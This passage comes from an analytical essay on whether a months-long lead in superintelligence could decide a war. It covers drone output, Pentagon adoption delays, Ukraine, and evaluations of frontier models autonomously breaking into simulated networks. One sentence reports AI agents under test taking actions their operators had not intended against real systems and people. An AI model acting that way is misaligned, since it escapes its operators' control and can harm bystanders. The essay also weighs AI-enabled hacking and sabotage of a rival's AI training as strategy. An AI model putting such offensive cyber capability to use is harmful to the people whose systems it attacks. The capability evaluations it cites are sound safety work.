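| Denain and Rivière | Yearly output of drones and robotic arms | 10 to 16 months | People |

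Several of these estimates come out near one year, but they measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Binder checks his robot numbers against Epoch's and finds them broadly comparable. His model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year, which fits Epoch's upper estimates only after allowing for the wait before the first factories open. That wait is especially damaging to a country with a short lead.

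### The tasks that stay slow

Most economists who study growth doubt that any of this will happen soon, mainly because an economy depends on many tasks at once, and the ones that stay slow hold back the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these slow tasks weak links.

In their model, output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, which means that plenty of one task cannot make up for too little of another. With two tasks and an elasticity of one half, the formula is simple:

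1 ÷ output = 1 ÷ (amount of task A) + 1 ÷ (amount of task B)

If the economy does two units each of tasks A and B, output is 1. If AI makes the amount of task A infinite while B stays the same, output rises only to 2. Fixed laboratory time limits the speed of research in the same way.

Jones and Tonetti fit a larger version of the model to data on American industries since 1950 and run it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If instead the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

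The forecasts are less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each year, a step they describe as "heroic". The bigger problem for this question is that both scenarios extend past patterns of automation, so neither describes a world in which AI becomes able to do nearly all cognitive work within a few years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones allows, and expects growth of at least 30%, compared with 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario.

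Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the dispute to weak links. The two sides disagree less about the theory than their forecasts suggest. Economists in Jones's tradition accept that growth could explode if machines did everything. Full automation is the condition because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts it, fast progress in some tasks cannot keep the whole economy accelerating while essential ones lag. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews the debate and cites a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also gets runaway growth, in a model that ends with every task automated.

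So the argument depends on how soon machines could do the last tasks, many of which are physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work takes far more computing than cognitive work. In its numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The example has only two tasks, and the 80-year gap follows from the assumed difference in computing requirements.

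Binder thinks the gap would be short. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have used similar machines for surgery and underwater construction. These machines can already do skilled work when a competent person controls them, and an AI that could do every remote job could presumably control them too. This is a good argument that existing hardware is good enough, but it is less convincing about speed, because people need years to learn most of these jobs and an AI would need practice with real objects, at least at first.

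Binder has a second answer, which holds even if tasks cannot replace each other at all. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could all move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that growth would take more than four years, longer than the leads in question. But the workers would have to learn the remaining task, and a lack of skills could slow growth long before output reached that limit.

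Some of the weak links that slow the whole economy matter less for arms production. Jones and Tonetti forecast the growth of the whole economy, including schools, hospitals and restaurants, but a country can build drones without more teachers. A shortage of one part can still halt arms production, as a shortage of reducers might for robots. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may make AI more dangerous before it makes anyone rich, because an attacker has to break only one link in a chain, for example by hacking the financial system.

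### Drones and interceptors

The growth estimates give a rough idea of how many of Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors a leader could build in one to three years. The next table shows the total number of drones made over the lead at different growth rates, starting from world output of 16 million a year, Epoch's estimate for 2025. The last column does the same for the newest Patriot interceptors, starting from American production of about 600 in 2025.

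| Output doubles every | Drones in 1 year | Drones in 2 years | Drones in 3 years | Interceptors in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 21 million | 56 million | 116 million | 4,300 |
| 10 months | 25 million | 82 million | 214 million | 8,000 |
| 6 months | 35 million | 173 million | 727 million | 27,000 |
| 4 months | 54 million | 485 million | 3.9 billion | 147,000 |

Only the fastest rate, sustained for three years, produces the billions of drones that Aschenbrenner expects. It is also the least likely to hold, because it applies to an economy already rebuilt around robots, and rebuilding it would use up most or all of the lead. The first two rows use the rates that Denain and Rivière think people could reach without superintelligence. They estimate directly that the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year three years after demand surged, and they consider 300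 to 500 million ambitious.

The drone figures are also for the whole world, and China makes most of the world's small drones. A country that began with a tenth of world production would get a tenth of each number in those columns. Most of today's drones carry cameras and need a pilot, so a leader would also have to redesign them. Even so, tens of millions of armed drones would be a huge force, since Ukraine and Russia have changed the way armies fight with a few million a year.

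Drones suit a short lead better than other weapons because a leader would not have to wait for large factories to be built. Ukraine's manufacturers began in workshops and passed two million drones a year without them. AI-directed human labour would also get more out of existing assembly lines in the first year. If it raised output fivefold almost at once, the world's present factories could make about 80 million drones a year, given enough motors and batteries.

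Interceptors are much harder to mass-produce, because the companies that make them already have long waiting lists for parts. Against a rival with 400 long-range missiles, even 1,000 interceptors per missile would come to 400,000, nearly three times the most optimistic figure in the table. The Patriot cannot stop an intercontinental missile, so the leader would have to mass-produce a new design, and it is unclear whether cheaper interceptors would be good enough. The table also assumes that growth begins on the first day of the lead. If new Western plants took two years to open, a leader with a two-year lead would spend it relying on the factories it had at the start.

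## How quickly armed forces take up new technology

A leader that had to fight with its existing factories would also have to rely on its existing armed forces, because armed forces take years to bring new weapons into use. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the 43 major programmes that have already delivered a first usable version took 11 years on average. Another 17 that have not yet delivered one are expected to take more than 12 years. That estimate is probably optimistic, since many of these programmes have postponed the tests and reviews leading up to delivery without changing the delivery date.

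These figures only approximate the fielding delay. GAO counts from the start of a programme, often before a working design exists, to the point when the first units can operate and maintain the weapon, which may be long before there are enough to make a military difference. It also leaves out classified programmes and most cheap weapons. Still, if a leader with a two-year lead took 11 years to field its first new weapons, its rival would by then have had superintelligence for nine years.

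GAO blames much of the delay on the Pentagon's process, in which officials fix requirements years in advance and engineers then develop hardware and software in separate steps. GAO contrasts this with leading commercial firms, which check regularly that a product is still worth building and invest more as the product shows promise. In the past year the Pentagon cancelled a light tank after more than seven years of development and cut a planned class of 20 frigates to two. The Air Force also recommended scrapping a control system for GPS satellites that had taken 13 years and more than $7 billion.

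A faster route is meant to take five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 large programmes that took it started with technologies that were not ready, and most of those not yet finished are still delayed by them. The F-15EX fighter, an update of a 1970s design, had proven technology from the start and reached full production within five years. Weapons designed by a superintelligence would lack that advantage unless it could prove the new technology before the programme began.

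### The Replicator drones

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator initiative to show that it could move faster. It promised "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous systems, for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months, at a cost of about $1 billion over two years. When the deadline passed in August 2025, the armed forces had received hundreds, according to several current and former officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025) and a separate report in The Washington Times (2025). The exact number is classified. A second round, on defences against drones, began in September 2024, and its first purchase was made in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

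Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator as deputy secretary of defence, and Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter. In *Move Fast and Scale*, they explain that the Pentagon normally takes one to two years to agree what commanders need and choose systems to provide it, because each office waits for the one before. Replicator's staff put everyone on the same secure call and chose the first systems in under four months. But the money was late, because Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months into the year it covered and never passed a regular one for 2025.

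Hicks and Sherman are defending their own programme, and they left office seven months before the deadline. They say it was on track when they left and that they do not know what happened afterwards. WJBC, a local radio station summarising a Wall Street Journal report, lists software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays. The staff saved perhaps a year of paperwork, but the programme still fell short, partly because of these problems.

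The Pentagon's next attempt, a $1.1 billion programme called Drone Dominance, buys small attack drones in six-month rounds and aims for more than 200,000 by 2027. The official order count in June 2026 was 30,000, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) counted only 20,000 on the programme's public scoreboard. The two accounts agree much more closely on deliveries. Companies had shipped about 3,000 drones, the Pentagon had formally accepted about 1,000 of them, and only one company had finished its order.

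The Pentagon has moved faster elsewhere. In 2026 it sent Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and about 1,300 attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

### AI models in the Pentagon

Even software, which should spread faster than hardware because it needs no assembly line, can take months to deploy. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, an unclassified Pentagon network that serves more than three million people (The Decoder, *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*). ChatGPT went live there on 31 August, more than six months later (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A delay of that length would use up about a quarter of a two-year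 lead, even though the product already existed.

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only such model on the classified networks where the armed forces plan missions and choose targets. American forces used it in the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and agreed in March to replace Claude with ChatGPT. By May, seven companies had deals for classified networks, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). The Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models only by October, according to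 Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

Commanders were thus willing to use a frontier model in real operations while people were still arguing about whether such models were reliable enough. But replacing it with another frontier model took more than half a year. The dispute was about who decides how the armed forces may use AI, so a more intelligent model would not have settled it. The Pentagon says its AI tools cut many tasks "from months to days" but has published no measurements to support this.

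### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

Ukraine shows how much faster an armed force can take up new technology when it is fighting for survival. An early estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) put Ukraine's use of cheap drones at up to 10,000 a month. By 2024 its manufacturers were making that many about every two days. Output rose from roughly 800,000 in 2023 to about two million in 2024, and the target for 2025 was four to five million. (Higher figures for 2024 seem to count what the factories could have made.) From 2023 to 2024, output doubled in about nine months, slightly faster than the best emergency rate that Denain and Rivière expect for drones. This growth depended on importing motors, batteries and other parts, mostly from China, which a country at war with China could not do.

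Russia's drone output grew as well, and each side soon found ways to blunt the other's new weapons.

| New weapon | In use from | Response | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish TB2 armed drones | February 2022 | Russia reorganised its air defences and shot them down | By the summer |
| American HIMARS guided rockets | June 2022 | Russia split up its ammunition stores and moved them out of range | Within months |
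| American Excalibur GPS-guided shells | 2022 | Russia jammed the GPS signal | About six weeks |
| Small attack drones steered by radio | 2023, in large numbers | Both sides jammed the radio link and welded cages onto vehicles | Within months |
| Drones steered through a fibre-optic cable | 2024 | Both sides hung nets over roads | By early 2025 |

The Excalibur figure comes from Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, who told Congress in 2024 that the shells' success rate had fallen from 70% to 6% in those six weeks. The fibre-optic drone was developed to counter jamming. It trails up to 20 kilometres of thin cable, so it has no radio signal to block, but the cable is also its weak point. Infantry now move in groups of two or three to avoid attracting drones, and trucks unload far behind the front.

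Drones remained useful despite these responses. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. They also estimated that drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment Ukraine was damaging or destroying. Both can be true because Ukraine had so many drones. But neither side has broken through, even with millions of drones each. Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2024.

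### Weisiger's case for small first-mover gains

Weisiger, the political scientist who doubts that AI would make occupations easier, bases much of his 2025 argument on wars like this one. He thinks the first country to use AGI in war would gain a real advantage, but a smaller one than people expect. He argues separately about better decisions and faster ones.

Better decisions help less than they seem to because the enemy is also trying to win. A sensible enemy varies its choices so that no single plan always beats it. Even a perfect planner would therefore lose a significant share of the time, so AGI might choose the best available plan and still lose. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded because Germany deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come. If their generals had understood sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they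 could have surrounded the attackers.

He also expects early military AI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find. In 2023 the American amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine used such a blind spot to win 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any human. Other researchers had found the weakness by computer.

Weisiger's point about unpredictability is weaker than he suggests. In 2017 the poker program Libratus lost thousands of hands to four top professionals but finished the 120,000-hand match far ahead. Mixing up your choices protects you fully only if you do it perfectly, which people don't. A war involves fewer repeated choices than that match, so luck matters more, but a planner that made slightly better choices in thousands of small engagements would gain from each of them.

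He also argues that modern firepower on land destroys any force that gathers in one place, so defenders spread out, hide, support one another with different weapons, and give up territory to gain time. Even a perfect plan for getting through such a defence would involve heavy losses. When Ukraine attacked prepared Russian lines with newly supplied Western tanks in June 2023, it advanced less than 20 kilometres on its main line of attack in about five months.

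Speed is a harder problem for Weisiger, who grants that swarms of fast drones, or sensors that reveal everything on the battlefield, might defeat defences like these. He replies that the enemy would adapt, as both sides have in Ukraine with jammers and nets, and would concentrate on whatever was hurting it most. No weapon would stay effective for long, so the leader would have to keep replacing its best systems, and how fast it could do so would limit what its AI achieved. AI would widen an already large gap against an army unprepared for modern war but help less against a capable one, partly because weaker AI, which the rival would also have, would already provide much of the benefit of fast decisions. AI would also make well-supplied defences even harder to attack.

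This argument is strong for a leader a few years ahead, which is roughly what Weisiger has in mind, but weaker for one whose research runs ten times faster than its rival's. Ukraine and Russia adapt at similar speeds, and both use parts that anyone can buy. If the leader needed two weeks to design a way round each countermeasure and the rival needed five months to invent one, the rival would nearly always be defending against a weapon the leader had already replaced. However, some defences, such as nets against drones, work against many designs at once, and a deep bunker protects against weapons that nobody has invented yet.

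### Spread through institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both from people and organisations adopting those products. They argue that inventions may come quickly but adoption is slow, because organisations have to change how they work and people rightly want proof before they trust AI where mistakes can kill. Their evidence includes an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did.

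Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, on the grounds that much of it is secret and that it follows its own dynamics, so applying their argument to war extends it beyond what they claim. The Pentagon's record partly supports the argument, since lawyers, budgets and contracts held back tools that already worked. But Claude was used in combat operations within about three years of its first release, which does not look like the caution they describe in hospitals and courts.

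### What superintelligence could speed up

The adoption times above may be a poor guide to superintelligence, because they come from people adopting tools that cannot run a weapons programme themselves. A superintelligence might do much of the work that now causes delay. It could design the weapon, write and check the software, simulate the tests, draft the contracts and plan the training. GAO lists unready technology, software flaws and bad test results among the causes of delay, and better engineering would help with all of them.

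Training time could also shrink. In the Pentagon's drone competition, soldiers with two hours of practice successfully flew the winning fibre-optic drone despite heavy jamming, whereas the tank crews of 1991 had trained for years.

Institutional delays are the easiest to remove, and people have already removed some without AI. Replicator cut a one-to-two-year process to under four months because a senior official insisted. In 2007 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made mine-resistant trucks the Pentagon's top priority, and the department fielded more than 10,000 in about two years. Hicks and Sherman call this an exception that depended on a nearly unlimited budget and on trucks that companies already knew how to build. But some delays exist for a reason. Legislatures vote on spending, and commanders want to know why they should trust a weapon that no human designed. A leader could skip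 these steps only by giving its AI authority that many governments would hesitate to hand over, even in an emergency.

Even without the paperwork, someone would still have to make the tools and parts, test the finished weapon, and ship it to the units that will use it. The P-51 Mustang, a fighter that Britain ordered in April 1940 while at war with Germany, gives a rough idea of how long this takes. The American manufacturer had a prototype in about four months, but the aircraft did not fly its first combat missions until the spring of 1942. If a superintelligence had designed it almost immediately, Britain would have saved about four months of those two years.

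Today's factories can deliver some new weapons much faster than others. Small drones can reach soldiers within months of a new design, as they do in Ukraine. For missiles and aircraft, two years looks fast for a country that has dropped its peacetime rules but still relies on human workers. Submarines take longer still, and the first of the US Navy's new Columbia class is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. Robots would shorten these times, but only once there were enough of them. In the first year or two of a lead, the leader could therefore expect to have at most new software and new drones in service in large numbers.

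A state that feared defeat would drop its peacetime rules, and it would probably spend more and accept more failures. But the country leading in superintelligence has less reason than its rival to fear defeat. Ukraine built its drone industry because a larger army had invaded it. The Pentagon had far more money and no invasion to repel, and the Replicator drone program it announced in the same period missed its target. If fear makes armed forces adopt technology faster, a short lead might speed up the country that is behind more than the one ahead.

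## Cyber attack as a route that needs no factories

A cyberattack avoids most of these delays, because the owner of an AI system that can break into computer networks can run thousands of copies of it the same day. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive therefore depends largely on hacking.

To give a decisive advantage, though, hacking would have to do something much harder than stealing secrets or causing a blackout. *Situational Awareness* suggests that it could "shut down pre-superintelligence militaries".

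### What AI systems can already do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for them to attack. Taking over one of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports.

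AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, and it has stronger protections and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrator control of the research network without hints. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI announced that two models had succeeded.

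| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, attacking 10,000 such networks would cost about $1.7 million, less than half the price of one of the newest Patriot interceptors.

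Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still introducing a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for cyber defenders in August 2026. The company began releasing Astra in September. Sol never succeeded, while Astra, which came only months later, always did. This is the best evidence so far that a lead of months could matter in hacking.

It also makes forecasting difficult. AISI estimates how quickly the cyber abilities of AI models double, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were already far above its earlier trends. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, but progress was still faster than predicted, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. A doubling time fitted to earlier years would have been too long for 2026, and no doubling time can be calculated from a test on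 which models go from no successes to all successes.

OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, the most dangerous category in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It later made Astra the first model it had placed there, in a statement quoted in OODAloop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*.

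Results are less dramatic on real software and hardware. The security company Irregular tested Astra and Sol on challenges sorted by difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category, Elite. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough.

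### What the tests leave out

AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse to help with hacking. That matters when judging the danger from criminals, but a government that controlled the leading model could do the same.

Other simplifications matter more for a war. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but no human or AI security team was watching for intruders. The network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old equipment that real organisations accumulate. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to test one starting point outside the network and one inside it in the next version.

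Twelve attempts is a small sample, even if all of them succeed. A model with a 78% success rate would get a perfect score in about one of every twenty sets of twelve attempts.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its tests showed.

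None of these ranges simulates a military network. Radars and missile launchers often run software that few outsiders have seen, and armed forces expect attacks in a crisis. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test took actions their operators had not intended, including against real systems and people.

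### Cyberattacks in war

Weisiger points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled an opponent's whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reason to use its full capabilities. Russia's hackers had practised on Ukraine for years before the 2022 invasion, and some of their attacks worked, but Ukraine recovered quickly.

| Date | Target | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three regional power companies | About 225,000 customers lost power | Within six hours |
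| December 2016 | A substation near Kyiv | Part of the city lost power | About an hour |
| February 2022 | Viasat satellite internet, which the Ukrainian armed forces used | Tens of thousands of modems stopped working across Europe | The armed forces switched to other links |
| April 2022 | Power substations | None, because Ukrainian defenders stopped the attack | Not needed |
| December 2023 | Kyivstar, the largest mobile operator | About 24 million customers lost service | About a week |

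The Viasat attack came about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, which is the timing military planners would want. It disrupted communications in the first hours of the war, but the Ukrainian army kept fighting and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

In a study of the first months of the war in Ukraine, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that Russia's destructive cyberattacks peaked in the first few weeks, then declined, and made little military difference compared with its missiles and artillery. One likely reason for the decline is that Russia used up the access it had gained before the war faster than its hackers could replace it. Breaking into a well-defended network takes time, and the hackers who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months.

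The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer describes a more general limit in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers want their attacks to be fast, powerful and controllable, but improving one usually makes the others worse. A quick attack leaves little time to learn how the target works, so it tends to do less damage or to spread where the attacker did not want it. In 2017 Russia released the destructive program NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread around the world and hit companies in Russia.

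AI could ease some of these limits. If an AI system can break into an unfamiliar network in fifteen hours, its owner does not need months to prepare for each target and will not run out of hackers. The war in Ukraine is therefore weak evidence about what thousands of expert AI hackers could do, but it does show how well a prepared country can recover. A week before the invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could move to computers abroad, and foreign technology companies helped defend its networks. In 2015 engineers restored the power by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand, which better hacking would not have prevented.

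Cyberattacks seem to help most when they support a short military operation. When American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, much of the city was dark, and President Trump hinted that American specialists had caused the blackout. An operation like that needs a blackout of a few hours, but a war between major powers would probably last much longer.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

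The main dispute about AI and hacking is whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Both sides look for the same flaws, but an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed, so the defender has to fix every flaw that matters. The defender does have some advantages, since it can read and change its own software's code and disconnect machines it cannot fix.

Mythos has already found thousands of serious flaws, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Finding a flaw helps a defender only if someone then repairs it, and the NCSC now advises organisations to do this within hours, but many cannot. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that energy companies, for example, depend on old equipment that its makers never meant to connect to the internet. Armed forces have a similar problem, because ships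 and aircraft stay in service for decades and engineers have to test every software change before a crew relies on it.

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Tidy reports in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos so that governments, technology companies and banks could secure their systems first. OpenAI gives approved defenders a less restricted model. Its public models refuse more than they used to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around its rules, up from 59% for Sol.

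This policy makes it harder for a country to use its lead as a weapon. If American companies use the leading AI to repair Windows or Linux, the repairs also protect Chinese computers that run them. If the United States keeps a flaw secret to attack China, its own hospitals and power companies remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw. A leader must therefore choose between defending itself well and keeping its best weapons. The choice is easier with software that only the rival uses, such as the programs inside its weapons, but the leader knows least about those programs.

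A guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as attacks on physical equipment or the use of insiders. A leader hopes to have better tools than its rival, but the rival would probably have a model about as good as the leader's was some months earlier, since Haigh expects freely available models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. The rival could use that model to find and fix its own flaws before a war.

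Whether that would be enough depends on whether a weaker AI can find the flaws that a stronger one would exploit. Zero Energy did not test this because nobody was defending the network. A more useful experiment would let Sol strengthen and guard a network before Astra attacked it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes the same three jobs for defensive AI: strengthening systems, spotting intruders and responding to them.

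The strongest defence is to keep a network disconnected from the outside, as armed forces do with many of their most important systems. Weisiger argues that even AGI would have no reliable way into such a network. The best-known program to breach one is Stuxnet, which America and Israel used to damage about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It probably got in on a USB stick. But Stuxnet needed years of preparation and someone to carry it in, and Iran replaced the centrifuges. A superintelligence might be very good at tricking or recruiting such people, but it would still have to wait for them to act.

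Armed forces cannot isolate all their systems, because drones, satellites and ships have to communicate and supplies often move through companies with ordinary computers. Encryption protects much of this communication, but CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that discoveries by leading AI companies, along with possible advances in quantum computing, are a "significant threat" to encryption. A leader that could read its rival's radio messages would gain a great deal without disabling anything. The rival might not notice, and replacing the encryption in every radio and satellite would probably take years.

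### What hacking alone would have to achieve

For hacking to decide a war, the leader would first have to reach most of the systems that the rival's forces need, including the isolated ones and the backups. The attacks would also have to be reliable. If the rival depends on 200 separate networks and each attack has a 90% chance of success, about 20 networks will still be working. That might be good enough against tanks and aircraft, but not against nuclear weapons, because a few surviving weapons could destroy cities.

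The leader could not properly rehearse the attack, either. It could practise on copies of the rival's systems only if it knew what they looked like, and testing on the real systems might reveal the attack. If the rival had changed a program that many of its networks shared, an attack that had always worked in rehearsal could fail on all of them at once.

The systems would then have to stay broken long enough for the leader to win by other means, because disabling a country's radars does not by itself take any territory. The coalition's ground attack in 1991 took four days, so an outage as long as Kyivstar's would have outlasted it. But the coalition had spent nearly six months moving its troops into place. A similar buildup would alert the leader's rival, which could then disconnect its networks and repair its software. If the leader attacked without warning, it would have to win with whatever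 forces were already nearby, so hacking would let it avoid waiting for new weapons only if its existing ones were ready to use.

Threatening a cyberattack is harder than threatening an air strike. A government that doubts the threat will want proof, and a demonstration shows its engineers what to fix. A leader that knew of thousands of undiscovered flaws could reveal some and still pose a threat. But if it had only a few excellent attacks, demonstrating them would weaken its threat.

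The leader would also have to protect its own companies and public services, because a rival's weaker AI might still be good enough to attack poorly defended targets. A recent hack of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called "AI-enabled", left some of its services offline for more than a week. Such attacks would not defeat an army, but they could make a government less willing to start a war.

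A leader might do better to use hacking to lengthen its lead. It could sabotage a rival's AI training runs without disabling any armed forces, and damage that looked like ordinary software faults might go unnoticed for some time. If the sabotage extended a six-month lead to two years, the leader would then have time to build drones and other weapons.

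## How large the present lead in AI is

The best American AI systems are roughly six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The shortest lead in Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War is a year. Even if weapons research ran ten times faster than today, a six-month lead would be worth only about four and a half years of military progress at today's pace.

Most of the measurements come from the research group Epoch AI and from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through the company that owns it. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair proxy for the gap between the two countries.

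| What was compared | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, many kinds of test | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, many kinds of test | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| Open-weight and closed models, short hacking tasks | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, simulated networks | June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
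| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch's hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### How the gap is measured

Epoch combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, its researchers measure the lead by finding how long ago the leading model scored no higher than the best trailing model released so far.

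Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The American frontier was at about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153. Kimi was therefore five months behind on the day of its release. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, which is why Epoch reports averages.

Epoch AI's headline figure of four months looks like the low end, because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in as few as 5% of recalculations, each using a random resample of the test results. If the open model has to have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the American frontier's rate of about 14 points a year.

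AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On one of the networks, The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 but then stopped making progress, which put its result level with that of a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. In its 2025 tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind.

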